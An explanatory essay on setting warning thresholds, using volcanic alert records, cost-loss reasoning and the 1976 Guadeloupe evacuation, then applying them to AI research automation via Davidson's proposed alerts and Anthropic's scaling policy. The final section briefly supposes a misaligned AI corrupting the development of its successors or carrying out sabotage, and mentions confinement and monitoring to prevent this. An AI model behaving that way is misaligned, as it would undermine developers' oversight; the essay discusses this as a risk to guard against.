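Volcanologists had been wary of false alarms since 1976, when an evacuation on Guadeloupe ended without a major eruption. At Pinatubo they warned officials that there might be one or two false alarms, and a nun who worked with the Aetas replied that her people would rather have a warning too early than too late. Looking back, the scientists wrote that Pinatubo "almost overtook us," and they thought they should have worried less about overstating the hazard and more about speeding up the evacuation plans.

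### Alert levels before 194 eruptions

Pinatubo is a poor guide to how alert levels usually perform, because scientists and officials are more likely to remember a success of that size than a small eruption that nobody expected. Winson and colleagues collected a broader record, comparing alert levels with the start dates of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. One of the colleagues, Chris Newhall, had helped design the Pinatubo scale. They included only volcanoes that already had alert levels and a continuous record. For each eruption, they examined the alert level from 30 days before it started until it ended, and sorted the results into five categories.

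| Category | What happened to the level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | It did not rise before or during the eruption | 75 | 39% |
| Too late | It first rose after the eruption had begun | 76 | 39% |
| Premature | It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Almost | It rose before the eruption, but not high enough | 28 | 14% |
| Timely | It rose in steps and was suitably high at the start | 10 | 5% |

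A sixth category, *unrest without eruption*, covers cases in which the level rose and came down again with no eruption in the next 30 days. These made up 33 percent of all alerts.

Winson and colleagues report two success rates. The first is the share of eruptions that had a suitable alert beforehand. They add "almost" to "timely", which gives 38 of 194 eruptions, or 19 percent when they add the rounded shares. The second is the share of alerts that suited the state of the volcano. It excludes the 75 missed eruptions, which had no alert, and counts unrest without eruption as a success. If the other four categories contain 119 alerts and make up 67 percent of the total, about 59 alerts were for unrest without eruption. The successes are then 28 + 10 + 59, or 97 of 178 alerts, which is 55 percent.

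The difference depends mostly on those 59 alerts. Winson and colleagues checked reports from the time and found that the volcanoes had been restless, so the levels had described their state accurately. A family that had left its farm for a month would still call such an alert a false alarm. If all 59 counted as failures, the second success rate would fall from 55 to 21 percent.

Neither figure measures how reliably observatories respond to unrest, because alert records leave out the times a volcano became restless and the observatory didn't change the level. Winson and colleagues say that, in their experience, many slight rises in unrest never lead to a change of level. Some of the decisions to leave the level unchanged were presumably right, since most slight unrest fades, but nobody can say how many.

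The paper also reports that missed and late alerts outnumber premature ones by 151 to 5, and suggests that observatories should raise their levels more freely. This comparison slightly favors early alerts, because the five premature cases include only volcanoes that went on to erupt, while most of the harm from alerting early comes from those that did not.

### Why some eruptions give more warning

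Large eruptions had timely alerts more often than small ones. Volcanologists grade size on the *volcanic explosivity index* (VEI), on which each step means roughly ten times as much material thrown out. Observatories had a suitable alert in place before about 30 percent of eruptions of VEI 3 or more. For the 154 eruptions of VEI 2 or less, only 3 percent of alerts were timely. Some of these small eruptions were brief steam explosions, which happen when hot rock or gas meets groundwater and may give no detectable sign beforehand. Even among the six eruptions of VEI 4 or more, only about a third had timely alerts, while about a third had alerts that came too late and about a third were missed.

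The type of vent also affects how much warning observatories get. An *open-vent* volcano erupts often and leaks gas continuously through a clear channel. A *closed-vent* volcano may be dormant for decades or centuries, and magma has to break through rock to get out, which sets off earthquakes that give observatories more notice. Observatories had a timely or almost timely alert before 29 percent of closed-vent eruptions, compared with 15 percent of open-vent eruptions. They missed 22 percent of eruptions at closed vents and 43 percent at open vents. However, closed vents also had more unrest without eruption, at 42 percent of alerts compared with 28 percent, probably because magma often rises and stalls several times before it breaks through.

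Better instruments helped most once a volcano had three or four seismometers nearby, together with GPS and gas measurements. At volcanoes monitored this well, 43 percent of eruptions had a timely or almost timely alert, compared with 14 percent at volcanoes with only one or two seismometers. Alerts without an eruption also became less common as monitoring improved. These figures may understate the benefit, because the researchers had to use the latest information on each network. If an observatory added instruments after an eruption it had not foreseen, that eruption would be counted under the improved network.

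Some of the variation comes from the people who choose the level. At Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013, the observatory kept the alert below its highest level while ash rose 7 to 10 kilometres, because there was little risk to people on the ground. It raised the alert to the highest level only when the lava dome at the summit was likely to collapse. That may have been sensible, but it means the same level can indicate different volcanic conditions depending on how many people live below the volcano.

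### Alaska's record

The Alaska Volcano Observatory mostly warns aircraft, since few people live near its volcanoes. Cameron and colleagues examined its notices for 53 eruptions at 20 volcanoes between 1989 and 2017. They adapted Winson and colleagues' categories but counted any formal notice before an eruption as a forecast, even if the colour code had only risen to yellow.

| Monitoring | Forecast | Detected after the start | Missed | Total |
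|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working seismic network | 7 | 14 | 0 | 21 |
| No working seismic network | 2 | 20 | 10 | 32 |
| All eruptions | 9 | 34 | 10 | 53 |

The seven forecasts at monitored volcanoes follow the same pattern as the worldwide record. Four of them came before eruptions of VEI 3 or more at volcanoes that had been quiet for over 15 years, and the observatory forecast every monitored eruption of that kind. Their lead times still ranged from about 18 hours, at Redoubt in 1989, to 130 days, at Redoubt in 2009.

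The observatory forecast only 3 of 16 eruptions at monitored volcanoes that erupted more often. Okmok had a dense seismic network in 2008, but clear earthquake activity began less than two hours before a VEI 4 eruption. Pavlof has erupted seven times since the observatory opened, and staff have never forecast the start. The volcano's magma channel stays hot and open, so magma can rise quickly without putting much pressure on the surrounding rock. The nearest seismometer is also more than four kilometres from the vent, and Cameron and colleagues think closer instruments might help.

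An alert issued after an eruption starts can still protect aircraft, which can change course in minutes if they are far enough from the ash. The observatory has therefore worked to detect eruptions sooner. In the decade before the study, its average delay for unforecast eruptions at monitored volcanoes fell from two days to about six hours. A village under the volcano would have gained little, because evacuation takes longer than a volcanic flow takes to arrive.

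Cameron and colleagues found that the observatory moved monitored volcanoes from green to yellow 31 times. An eruption followed in six cases and was already in progress in eight. The other 17 cases had no confirmed eruption. They classify only one episode as a false alarm in the strict sense. In October and November 1992, the observatory twice raised Spurr to red and announced that a large eruption was likely within 24 to 48 hours, but none came.

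### Japan's levels after Ontakesan and Asamayama

Japan introduced its volcanic alert levels in 2007 and was using them at 49 volcanoes by March 2025. Any level above 1 comes with a warning that an eruption is possible. These warnings matter even for small eruptions because many Japanese craters are popular with hikers.

Ontakesan's 2014 eruption killed 63 people. The warning signs had been weaker than those before its previous eruption, in 2007, and the Japan Meteorological Agency had not raised the alert level. The agency then reviewed its alert-level criteria for every volcano and began publishing them in 2016.

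The agency's long record at Asamayama included five periods of swelling ground, earthquakes and increased gas between 2000 and 2018, all accompanied by eruptions. But on 7 and 25 August 2019, while the alert level was 1, the volcano had two small eruptions with none of these signs. When Takagi and Yamasato re-examined the earthquake data, they found that five days before the first eruption, low-frequency earthquakes had dropped from about 30 a day to six or fewer, while high-frequency ones had become more common. They think the channel had become partly blocked, so gas no longer escaped and pressure built up below.

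In 2024 the agency added a criterion for this pattern, which compares the average daily number of earthquakes over three days with the average over 30 days. The level rises to 2 if low-frequency earthquakes fall to a tenth of their 30-day average or less, high-frequency earthquakes rise to at least 1.7 times theirs, and the 30-day average for low-frequency earthquakes is at least 25 a day. Under this rule, the level would have risen 75 hours before the first eruption. It would still have been at 2 during the second, because the agency keeps a raised level for about a month.

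This evidence is weaker than it looks. Takagi and Yamasato found the thresholds by trial and error on the same eruptions that the rule was supposed to catch, so the next blocked channel at Asamayama will be a fairer test. Only the month-long wait would have covered the second eruption, because the full criterion was not met again before it. A similar change in September 2019 led to no eruption, and the rule excludes that change only because it requires 25 earthquakes a day.

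Takagi and Yamasato also counted the results for the whole country from December 2007 to March 2025. In 69 periods of unrest or eruption, there were 14 hits, 45 warnings with no eruption and 10 eruptions with no prior warning. They use a *threat score* from weather forecasting:

threat score = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 14/69 = 0.20.

They describe this as consistent with the 19 percent that Winson and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things, because the 19 percent is a share of eruptions only and leaves out false alarms. Comparing all three records on the same two scales is fairer.

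| Record | Eruptions with an alert in force beforehand | Alerts before any eruption that an eruption then followed |
|---|---|---|
| Winson and colleagues, 11 countries | 38 of 194 (20%) | 38 of about 102 (37%) |
| Cameron and colleagues, Alaska | 9 of 53 (17%) | 6 of 23 (26%), monitored volcanoes only |
| Takagi and Yamasato, Japan | 14 of 24 (58%) | 14 of 59 (24%) |

On this basis, the share of eruptions that followed a warning was much larger in Japan than in the other two records. Japan continuously monitors all its volcanoes that have alert levels, which probably explains part of the difference. But about three quarters of its warnings ended without an eruption, much as in Alaska. The numbers are small, and the three groups of researchers defined eruptions and periods of unrest slightly differently.

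An observatory can also improve its score by keeping the alert level raised. Sakurajima in southern Japan erupts so often that its level has never returned to 1 since the scheme began. Its threat score, counted by days instead of by warnings, is 0.59, the best of the volcanoes that Takagi and Yamasato single out. Satsuma-Iojima scores 0.002, with six days of successful warning out of 3,933. A hiker at either volcano would learn little from seeing a warning in force.

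### Whakaari/White Island in 2019

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano off the coast of New Zealand that tourists used to visit by boat and helicopter. New Zealand's monitoring agency, GeoNet, uses an alert scale from 0 to 5. At the time of the deadly eruption in December 2019, the level was 2, which stood for "moderate to heightened volcanic unrest", and tours were still running.

GeoNet stated on its website that the alert level reflects the volcano's current state and does not forecast future activity, and that an eruption may occur at any level. The previous eruption, in 2016, had come at level 1, when nobody was on the island. Level 2 was probably accurate by that definition. But someone deciding whether to land wants to know what the volcano may do in the next few hours, and a number near the middle of the scale looks like a forecast.

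The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* reports that GeoNet raised the level to 4 after the eruption on Monday and lowered it to 3 later that day. On Thursday it returned to 2 because the eruption had stopped. The same day, volcanologists said that increasing tremor had raised the chance of another eruption within 24 hours to between 50 and 60 percent. The level was also 2 on Monday morning, when visitors were still going ashore, so a boat operator who relied on it would have concluded on Thursday that the island was just as safe as it had been then.

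## Weighing false alarms against late warnings

Closing Whakaari whenever it became restless would have cost tour operators many days of income, mostly on days when nothing would have happened. But people died because it stayed open at level 2. Anyone who sets an alert threshold has to trade one kind of loss against the other, and if both can be estimated, a simple rule shows where to set it.

### The cost-loss rule

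Suppose a shop owner can put up a flood barrier for $10,000. If the river floods and the barrier is down, the damage is $200,000. Call the cost of acting C, the loss it prevents L and the probability of a flood p. Acting costs C whether or not the flood comes. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

Here C/L is 5 percent. At a 10 percent chance of flooding, doing nothing costs $20,000 on average, twice the price of the barrier. At 2 percent it costs $4,000, so the barrier isn't worth putting up.

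An owner who follows this rule will have many false alarms. If the chance of a flood is exactly 5 percent, the barrier goes up for nothing 19 times out of 20. The rule also assumes that gains and losses average out over many decisions. If a single flood would bankrupt the owner, he or she has good reason to raise the barrier at a lower probability.

Most protective actions prevent only part of the loss. If the barrier keeps out a fraction e of the damage, acting costs C + p(1 − e)L, and the threshold rises to

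p > C/(eL).

A barrier that prevents half the damage is worth putting up only above 10 percent.

Many actions also lose effect with delay. Suppose the barrier would prevent 80 percent of the damage if the owner started now, but only 60 percent if she waited for the next forecast, which will settle whether the flood is coming. Waiting saves her C if there is no flood, but costs her an extra fifth of L if there is one. She should start now when

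p × 0.2 × L > (1 − p) × C,

which works out at p > 20 percent. Without another forecast to wait for, she should act above 6.25 percent. If waiting cost her 60 percentage points of protection instead of 20, she should start at about 8 percent. If it cost her nothing, she should always wait. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises*, officials can similarly leave an evacuation until scientists are quite sure of an eruption, provided that everyone can get out within hours.

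### How a threshold moves both errors

The rule requires a probability, but an observer usually starts with a reading. Suppose a hypothetical observatory summarises unrest in a single index. The index peaks at an average of 40 in 900 episodes without an eruption, and at an average of 60 in 100 episodes that end in one. Both sets of peaks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so they overlap. The table assigns a penalty of 1 to every alert, true or false, and a penalty of either 20 or 5 to every missed eruption.

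| Alert threshold | False alarms, of 900 | Missed eruptions, of 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 50 | 1,070 | 320 |
| 55 | 60 | 31 | 749 | 284 |
| 50 | 143 | 16 | 547 | 307 |
| 45 | 278 | 7 | 511 | 406 |
| 40 | 450 | 2 | 588 | 558 |

Lowering the threshold always reduces misses and adds false alarms, with more false alarms per avoided miss as the threshold falls. Going from 60 to 55 avoids 19 misses and adds 40 false alarms, while going from 45 to 40 avoids 5 misses and adds 172. For the same volcano and instruments, the best of these thresholds is 45 if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and 55 if it is 5 times as bad.

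At a threshold of 45, three quarters of the alerts are false. About the same share of Japan's volcanic warnings ended without an eruption, so that share of false alerts does not by itself mean that a threshold is too low.

Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. If new instruments raised the average peak before eruptions from 60 to 70, a threshold of 55 would still give 60 false alarms, but 7 misses instead of 31. Winson and colleagues found a similar effect at well-monitored volcanoes.

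### Evacuation thresholds for Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei

Warner Marzocchi, an Italian volcanologist, and Gordon Woo, a risk analyst in London, have applied the rule to the volcanoes around Naples. In *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions* (Woo, 2008), the criterion depends on the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to the evacuation. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, write it as

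C/L = (R/V)/E.

R is the cost of the evacuation per person, V is what society will pay to save one life, and E is the share of people whose lives the evacuation would save if the volcano erupted.

They take R as €8,000, the economic loss per person from three months away. They base V on an offer the authorities made to residents of the *red zone*, the area around Vesuvius that officials plan to evacuate before an eruption. A family that moved out for good would receive €30,000, or about €8,600 a person. A resident's chance of dying in an eruption over the next 40 years is roughly 1 percent, so the offer values a life saved at about €860,000. They round this down to €800,000, so R/V is 1 percent.

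E comes from simulations in which a pyroclastic flow covers 10 to 20 percent of the surrounding area. Some people will not have left in time, so E is set at 10 percent. The threshold is then 0.01/0.10, or a 10 percent probability of eruption.

Marzocchi and Woo call their figures illustrative and expect the civil protection authorities to revise many of them. The threshold is sensitive to each figure. It doubles to 20 percent if leaving would save the lives of only 5 percent of evacuees, and falls to 2 percent if society would pay €4 million to save a life.

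The same method gives a reason not to evacuate people further out. Only about one in ten eruptions big enough to threaten the red zone would also threaten a wider *yellow zone*, so even if scientists were certain of an eruption, the chance of one that large would be about 10 percent. At that probability, evacuating the yellow zone is worthwhile only if it would save the lives of more than a tenth of its residents, which Marzocchi and Woo think unlikely.

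Campi Flegrei, west of Naples, is a wide volcanic depression where the next vent could open in many places. Marzocchi and Woo divide it into squares one kilometre across and estimate the monthly probability that a pyroclastic flow will reach each square. A flow would kill nearly everyone in a square it reached, so E is about 1 and the threshold falls to 1 percent. The 1 percent is the chance of a flow reaching a particular square, whereas the 10 percent at Vesuvius is the chance of an eruption that would hit only part of the zone, so the lower threshold does not mean that they are ten times as cautious at Campi Flegrei. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* uses a similar threshold of 0.826 percent in its maps for the scattered vents of Auckland, New Zealand.

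Under a 10 percent threshold, volcanologists are expected to support an evacuation that they think will probably be unnecessary. Marzocchi and Woo point out that a scientist's interests favour waiting, because a false alarm damages the reputation of whoever called it, while a scientist who waited can say that the evidence was incomplete. In eruption exercises near Naples and Auckland, they noticed a tendency to wait until the probability was fairly high.

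They also have a rule for officials who want to wait for one more bulletin. It works like the shop owner's choice, except that residents who could no longer get out in time take the place of the lost protection. If C/L is 10 percent and the threat is as likely to fall as to rise, officials should evacuate at once if waiting would strand more than another 10 percent of residents. If the threat is four times as likely to rise as to fall, the threshold drops to 2.5 percent. Around Naples, where traffic could block the roads, a delay of a day or two might easily strand that many.

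### La Soufrière de Guadeloupe, 1976

La Soufrière is a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Earthquakes there began to increase in July 1975, and by March 1976 the monthly number was about 40 times the usual. An explosion on 8 July 1976 darkened the area for 20 minutes, and 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Many remembered that Mount Pelée, on nearby Martinique, had killed tens of thousands in 1902.

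Scientists disagreed about the cause. If heat was only turning groundwater to steam, the main danger was close to the summit. If magma was rising, pyroclastic flows might reach the towns. On 10 August J. Tomblin, who headed a seismic research unit in Trinidad, estimated a 25 percent chance that magma was present. If it was, he put the chance of a large eruption at 50 percent, which makes the combined chance of magma and a large eruption 12.5 percent.

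Within three days, other scientists reported that 40 percent of an ash sample was fresh volcanic glass, which would mean new magma was near the surface. On 15 August the prefect, the French government's representative on the island, ordered a full evacuation. About 73,600 people left, and some 2,000 refused. The French president had asked for a "zero risk policy" in May. Under the cost-loss rule, such a policy means a threshold close to zero.

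The glass turned out to be old pumice from an eruption around 1530. The volcano had produced 26 steam explosions by March 1977, but no magma reached the surface and nobody died. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, write that the evacuation lasted four to six months. It cost about $342 million at the time, not counting uninsured belongings and grazing livestock.

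In *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (2014), Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues tried to work out what the evidence had justified. They built a *Bayesian belief network*, a model that calculates how each observation changes the probability of something that can't be observed directly, such as rising magma. Seven volcanologists, including the paper's authors, estimated the strength of each link and gave a range for their uncertainty. The team then entered the observations available in 1976 and ran the network 10,000 times.

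The estimated probability of a magmatic eruption within three months rose to about 30 percent on 9 July, dipped slightly in mid-August and peaked at the end of the month. On 31 August the average estimates were 40 percent for a magmatic eruption and 50 percent for no eruption. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the decision to evacuate was rational and defensible. However, the experts knew how the crisis had ended, and the team concedes that some of the probabilities may be too high. The team also included the mistaken glass report as evidence in the network, just as the prefect had to consider it at the time.

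These probabilities can go into Marzocchi and Woo's formula. The evacuation cost about $4,600 per person. If a tenth of the evacuees would have owed their lives to it, as at Vesuvius, Tomblin's 12.5 percent justifies the expense only if a life is worth at least $370,000 in 1976 money, or roughly $1.4 million in 2008 prices. That is slightly more than the €800,000 that Marzocchi and Woo used. At 30 percent, the required value falls by more than half. The evacuation was borderline on Tomblin's figures and easy to justify on the later ones, although nobody in August 1976 knew it would last for months.

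The best-known critic of the evacuation was Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Paris institute responsible for La Soufrière. McBirney (1998) recalls that Tazieff called it a costly over-reaction. In *What is to be forecast*, Tazieff (1979) argued that the volcano could not produce a pyroclastic flow. His reasons were that the gas vents were below 200°C, too cool for fresh magma nearby, and that the composition of their gases had not changed for three years. He added that the ejected rock was all old and that the earthquakes came from depths of 2 to 6 kilometres, where the rock had to be solid enough to break.

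Tazieff was right about the glass and the outcome, but Hincks and colleagues find his certainty hard to justify on the evidence of the time, which included no reliable measurements of sulphur dioxide. Tazieff also argued that no volcanic disaster had come at the very start of an eruption, so there was always time to react. An explosion at La Soufrière's summit injured him on 30 August 1976. Sudden explosions at Ontakesan and Whakaari have since killed visitors, though the victims were near the crater and not in a town.

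That November, an international committee endorsed the August evacuation but recommended that people go home. Many residents judged the evacuation by what happened afterwards, and Komorowski and colleagues report that some still consider it unnecessary. The evacuation also hastened the move of the banana port from Basse-Terre, the island's capital, and left a lasting distrust of scientists.

### Evidence on warning fatigue

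The cost-loss rule treats each alarm separately, but a false alarm may make people less likely to respond to the next one. If F is the expected increase in later losses from a false alarm, the shop owner's threshold becomes (C + F)/(L + F). It rises from 5 percent to 5.9 percent if F is $2,000, and to 13.6 percent if F is $20,000. Evidence that false alarms reduce later responses therefore doesn't justify a much higher threshold unless the effect is large.

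Tornado warnings provide some of the best data, because the United States issues thousands of them and about three quarters are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. The study controlled for other causes of casualties but did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

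Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people across four surveys in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with each county's record of tornado warnings. The actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people said they took protective action. Most respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, which may explain why the local record made so little difference. But an earlier survey by Trainor and colleagues (2015), *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found less protective action in counties with more false alarms.

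Evidence from hurricanes is closer to the volcanic case because people have to leave home, which is more disruptive than sheltering in a basement. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed coastal residents of North and South Carolina after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened the region within two months of each other. Earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people left.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested whether false alarms make people less likely to follow later warnings. Participants repeatedly decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. They followed advice less often when it produced more false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Participants decided best when they also saw the probability of freezing.

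These studies suggest that false-alarm fatigue occurs in some settings but is too small or inconsistent to justify raising thresholds much for short, cheap actions. None of them included people who had lost months of income to a false alarm. Guadeloupe has not needed a second mass evacuation of that kind, so nobody knows whether distrust of scientists would keep people at home.

Belief in warning fatigue can delay warnings even where the fatigue itself is weak. *Scientists’ views about lay perceptions of volcanic hazard and risk* surveyed 95 volcanologists from 25 countries and asked whether people stop taking warnings seriously if there are too many. It treats worry about how the public will react as a likely influence on when scientists decide to warn.

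### Costs and decisions in the three fields

| | Reactor trip | International health alarm | Volcanic evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | Usually up to a few million dollars in lost electricity, plus a small safety risk | Trade and travel bans, unused vaccine | Lost income, homes and crops left untended; $342 million on Guadeloupe |
| Cost of a miss | Damaged fuel, possibly a radioactive release | Illness and death in many countries | Deaths on the slopes, sometimes thousands |
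| Time available | Usually seconds | Days to weeks | Minutes to months |
| Who pays for a false alarm | The plant's owner | The country that reported the outbreak, and governments that bought vaccine | Evacuees, local businesses and the state |
| Who decides | Equipment, at a setpoint that engineers calculated | WHO's Director-General declares; governments choose their measures | Scientists advise or set the level; officials usually order people out |

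A reactor's owner pays for spurious trips and can reduce them. A government that reports an outbreak also pays if the alarm is false, but an early report mostly benefits other countries, so the government has a reason to wait. Near a volcano, the people whose lives an evacuation may save also bear most of its cost, but they do not control the decision.

Reactor engineers calculated much of their trade-off but chose some amounts by judgement, such as Arnholt's extra 55 psi. They start from the safety limit and reduce false trips only as far as that limit allows, usually without comparing C with L for each setpoint.

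Japan's volcanic criteria were based on the unrest before past eruptions, regardless of the consequences of a false alarm. An eruption followed 24 percent of Japan's warnings, so if forecasters chose the more threatening cases, the lowest probability of eruption at which they would warn was below 24 percent. WHO's balance between false alarms and late warnings developed through practice and dispute. Critics of its response to H1N1 thought it had raised the alarm too readily, while its critics in early 2020 thought it had waited too long. Neither episode led to a stated probability at which the Director-General should declare an emergency.

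### Graded responses

Taking small steps first can reduce the cost of early alarms. Each step has its own cost-loss ratio, and so its own threshold. Suppose an eruption would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Putting buses and drivers on standby costs 1 unit and would prevent 100 units of that loss by speeding up an evacuation, so it is worth doing when the probability of an eruption is above 1 percent. Moving hospital patients costs 5 units and would also save 100, so its threshold is 5 percent. A full evacuation costs 70 units and would save 700, so its threshold is 10 percent.

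Marzocchi and Woo recommend cheap preparations while the probability of an eruption is still low, such as putting emergency services on alert and shutting down some critical equipment. They also recommend evacuating frail people before healthy ones, because frail people take longer to leave and are more likely to die from ash or breathing difficulties. Early evacuation would therefore save a larger share of them.

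The authorities on Guadeloupe took some of these steps. They moved 1,400 hospital patients after the July explosion, more than a month before the full evacuation. From 6 September they let people return to work by day in most areas, and later that month they installed sirens in areas open by day. Each concession made the evacuation less of a burden to maintain, and officials could withdraw a concession more quickly than they could repeat the whole evacuation.

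International health law allows less gradual escalation. Countries can prepare quietly before WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), but WHO still has no lower formal alarm to prompt them to do so.

A graded response works only if the hazard stays at each level long enough for people to complete that level's response. Marzocchi and Woo describe some eruptions whose probability climbs gradually, some whose probability rises in a few large jumps, and some that give almost no sign until the last few days. Okmok's 2008 eruption came with so little warning that there would barely have been time to call in the drivers.

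## Warning thresholds for automated AI research

*AI research automation* is the use of AI to do part or all of the work of developing AI. An alert triggered only after AI had replaced every human researcher might come too late.

AI can speed up research long before it replaces the researchers. If AI did half the work on a project almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take about half as long. If AI did three quarters, the project would take about a quarter as long. Real projects would gain less, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

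In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that several leading developers report that AI writes most of their new code. The researchers know of no system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Developers don't report systematically on how much of their research is automated, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much faster that research has become.

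Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in November 2026 that AI could speed up model development so much that the company could not develop, test and introduce safety and security measures fast enough to keep up, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In that case, putting safeguards in place would take longer than the time between the warning and the danger.

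### Davidson's two alerts

In March 2025, Tom Davidson proposed thresholds based on the *speed-up factor*, the current pace of AI progress divided by the pace in a baseline period. He counts only software progress, which comes from better algorithms, data and ways of using a model, not from more chips. With 2020–23 as the baseline, he sets the danger point at a speed-up factor of three and the alert threshold at two.

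A developer can estimate its software progress by measuring how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls. If that amount had been halving every 12 months, tripling the pace would make it halve every four months. After a year, the developer could get eight times as much out of the same chips. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, two successive OpenAI models, in one year without using more computing power for training. The new jump would be more dangerous because it would start from AI that was already extremely capable. He also expects that the pace might soon rise to well over three times the earlier rate.

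He also worries about competition. Today, a developer that wants to move faster often has to wait for new chips or raise money to buy more, and rivals can roughly judge its progress from the chips it owns. Rapid software progress would weaken both checks. Developers might then cut corners for fear that a rival was about to get far ahead, and a company with a very capable AI workforce could gain power faster than regulators could respond.

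Davidson's main alert goes off when a developer makes three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the cause. For example, if the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving every year, it would have to fall to an eighth within 18 months. He chose a long period so that a brief lucky run would be less likely to set off the alert. If AI were very likely the cause, one year's progress in six months would be enough. He wants developers to measure their progress every two months, and to use staff surveys and randomised trials if they are unsure whether AI is responsible. A developer that saw the pace of progress double but did not know why would pause while it investigated.

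The long period also delays the alert. If the pace tripled overnight from the baseline, the developer would be at the danger point immediately, but the alert would go off only nine months later, when the previous 18 months contained three years' worth of progress. The six-month version would still take three months to go off.

Davidson therefore adds an alert based on what a model can do alone. In his example, the developer gives each new model ten AI research tasks and the best available tools. If the model can't do five of them, the developer can argue that it won't speed up progress significantly. The test must be easy enough that a model capable of tripling the pace would almost certainly pass, but it doesn't have to measure the speed-up.

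An easy test will produce false alarms. If a model passes but the developer doubts that it could speed up research much, Davidson proposes that the developer pause, give a few employees access and measure the effect on their work. If the developer then decided to continue, it would review the decision every month for six months and set a new test that would trigger another pause.

Of the safeguards that would let a developer continue after either alert, Davidson gives priority to these:

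- security that can withstand a well-resourced government and the developer's own best AI;
- training, confinement and monitoring that together prevent a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, from corrupting the development of its successors;
- a responsible outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve AI capabilities rapidly.

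He also suggests that each developer set itself a speed limit, which it could exceed to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. He does not attach that exception to the pause. He calls his proposal a rough research note and only sketches the protective measures, so a developer that adopted it would still have to decide how much protection is enough.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

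Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a single threshold for automated AI research, which the company can reach in either of two ways:

- Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

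Under the definition of dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI's overall capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that if the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

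Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If the computing power used for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

This is a more demanding test than Davidson's doubling, because software is only part of overall progress and has to more than double its pace to double the total, unless computing power also grows faster. If computing power still grew only threefold in that year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81 times. That would be three normal years of software progress in one year, which is Davidson's danger point. His alert, at twice the normal software progress, would correspond to a combined gain of only 27 times. These figures are only roughly comparable because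 the two baselines cover different periods.

Anthropic can make up for this by acting on a forecast, since expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

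The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met when AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, because the trend might simply continue. For example, AI might double the pace of progress while slower growth in computing power cancels the gain. But if growth in computing power then recovered, progress could suddenly accelerate, even though AI's contribution had been large for some time. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

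The policy does not name a danger point above the threshold, so it has no explicit margin. Anthropic's original 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing models was not mature enough to show how large a buffer should be. Reactor engineers, by contrast, can use test data to calculate how much room to leave for instrument error.

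The 2025 policy had a lower level for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level work. The current policy omits it, although Anthropic writes that adding earlier thresholds that trigger less demanding measures may be sensible. A separate threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. This threshold could apply before progress doubles, especially to AI that works on its own successors inside a company.

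### What Anthropic must do at its threshold

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. The assessment needs the approval of the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' AI already poses.

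Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her judgement had no formal effect because, under the policy, outsiders cannot trigger the threshold.

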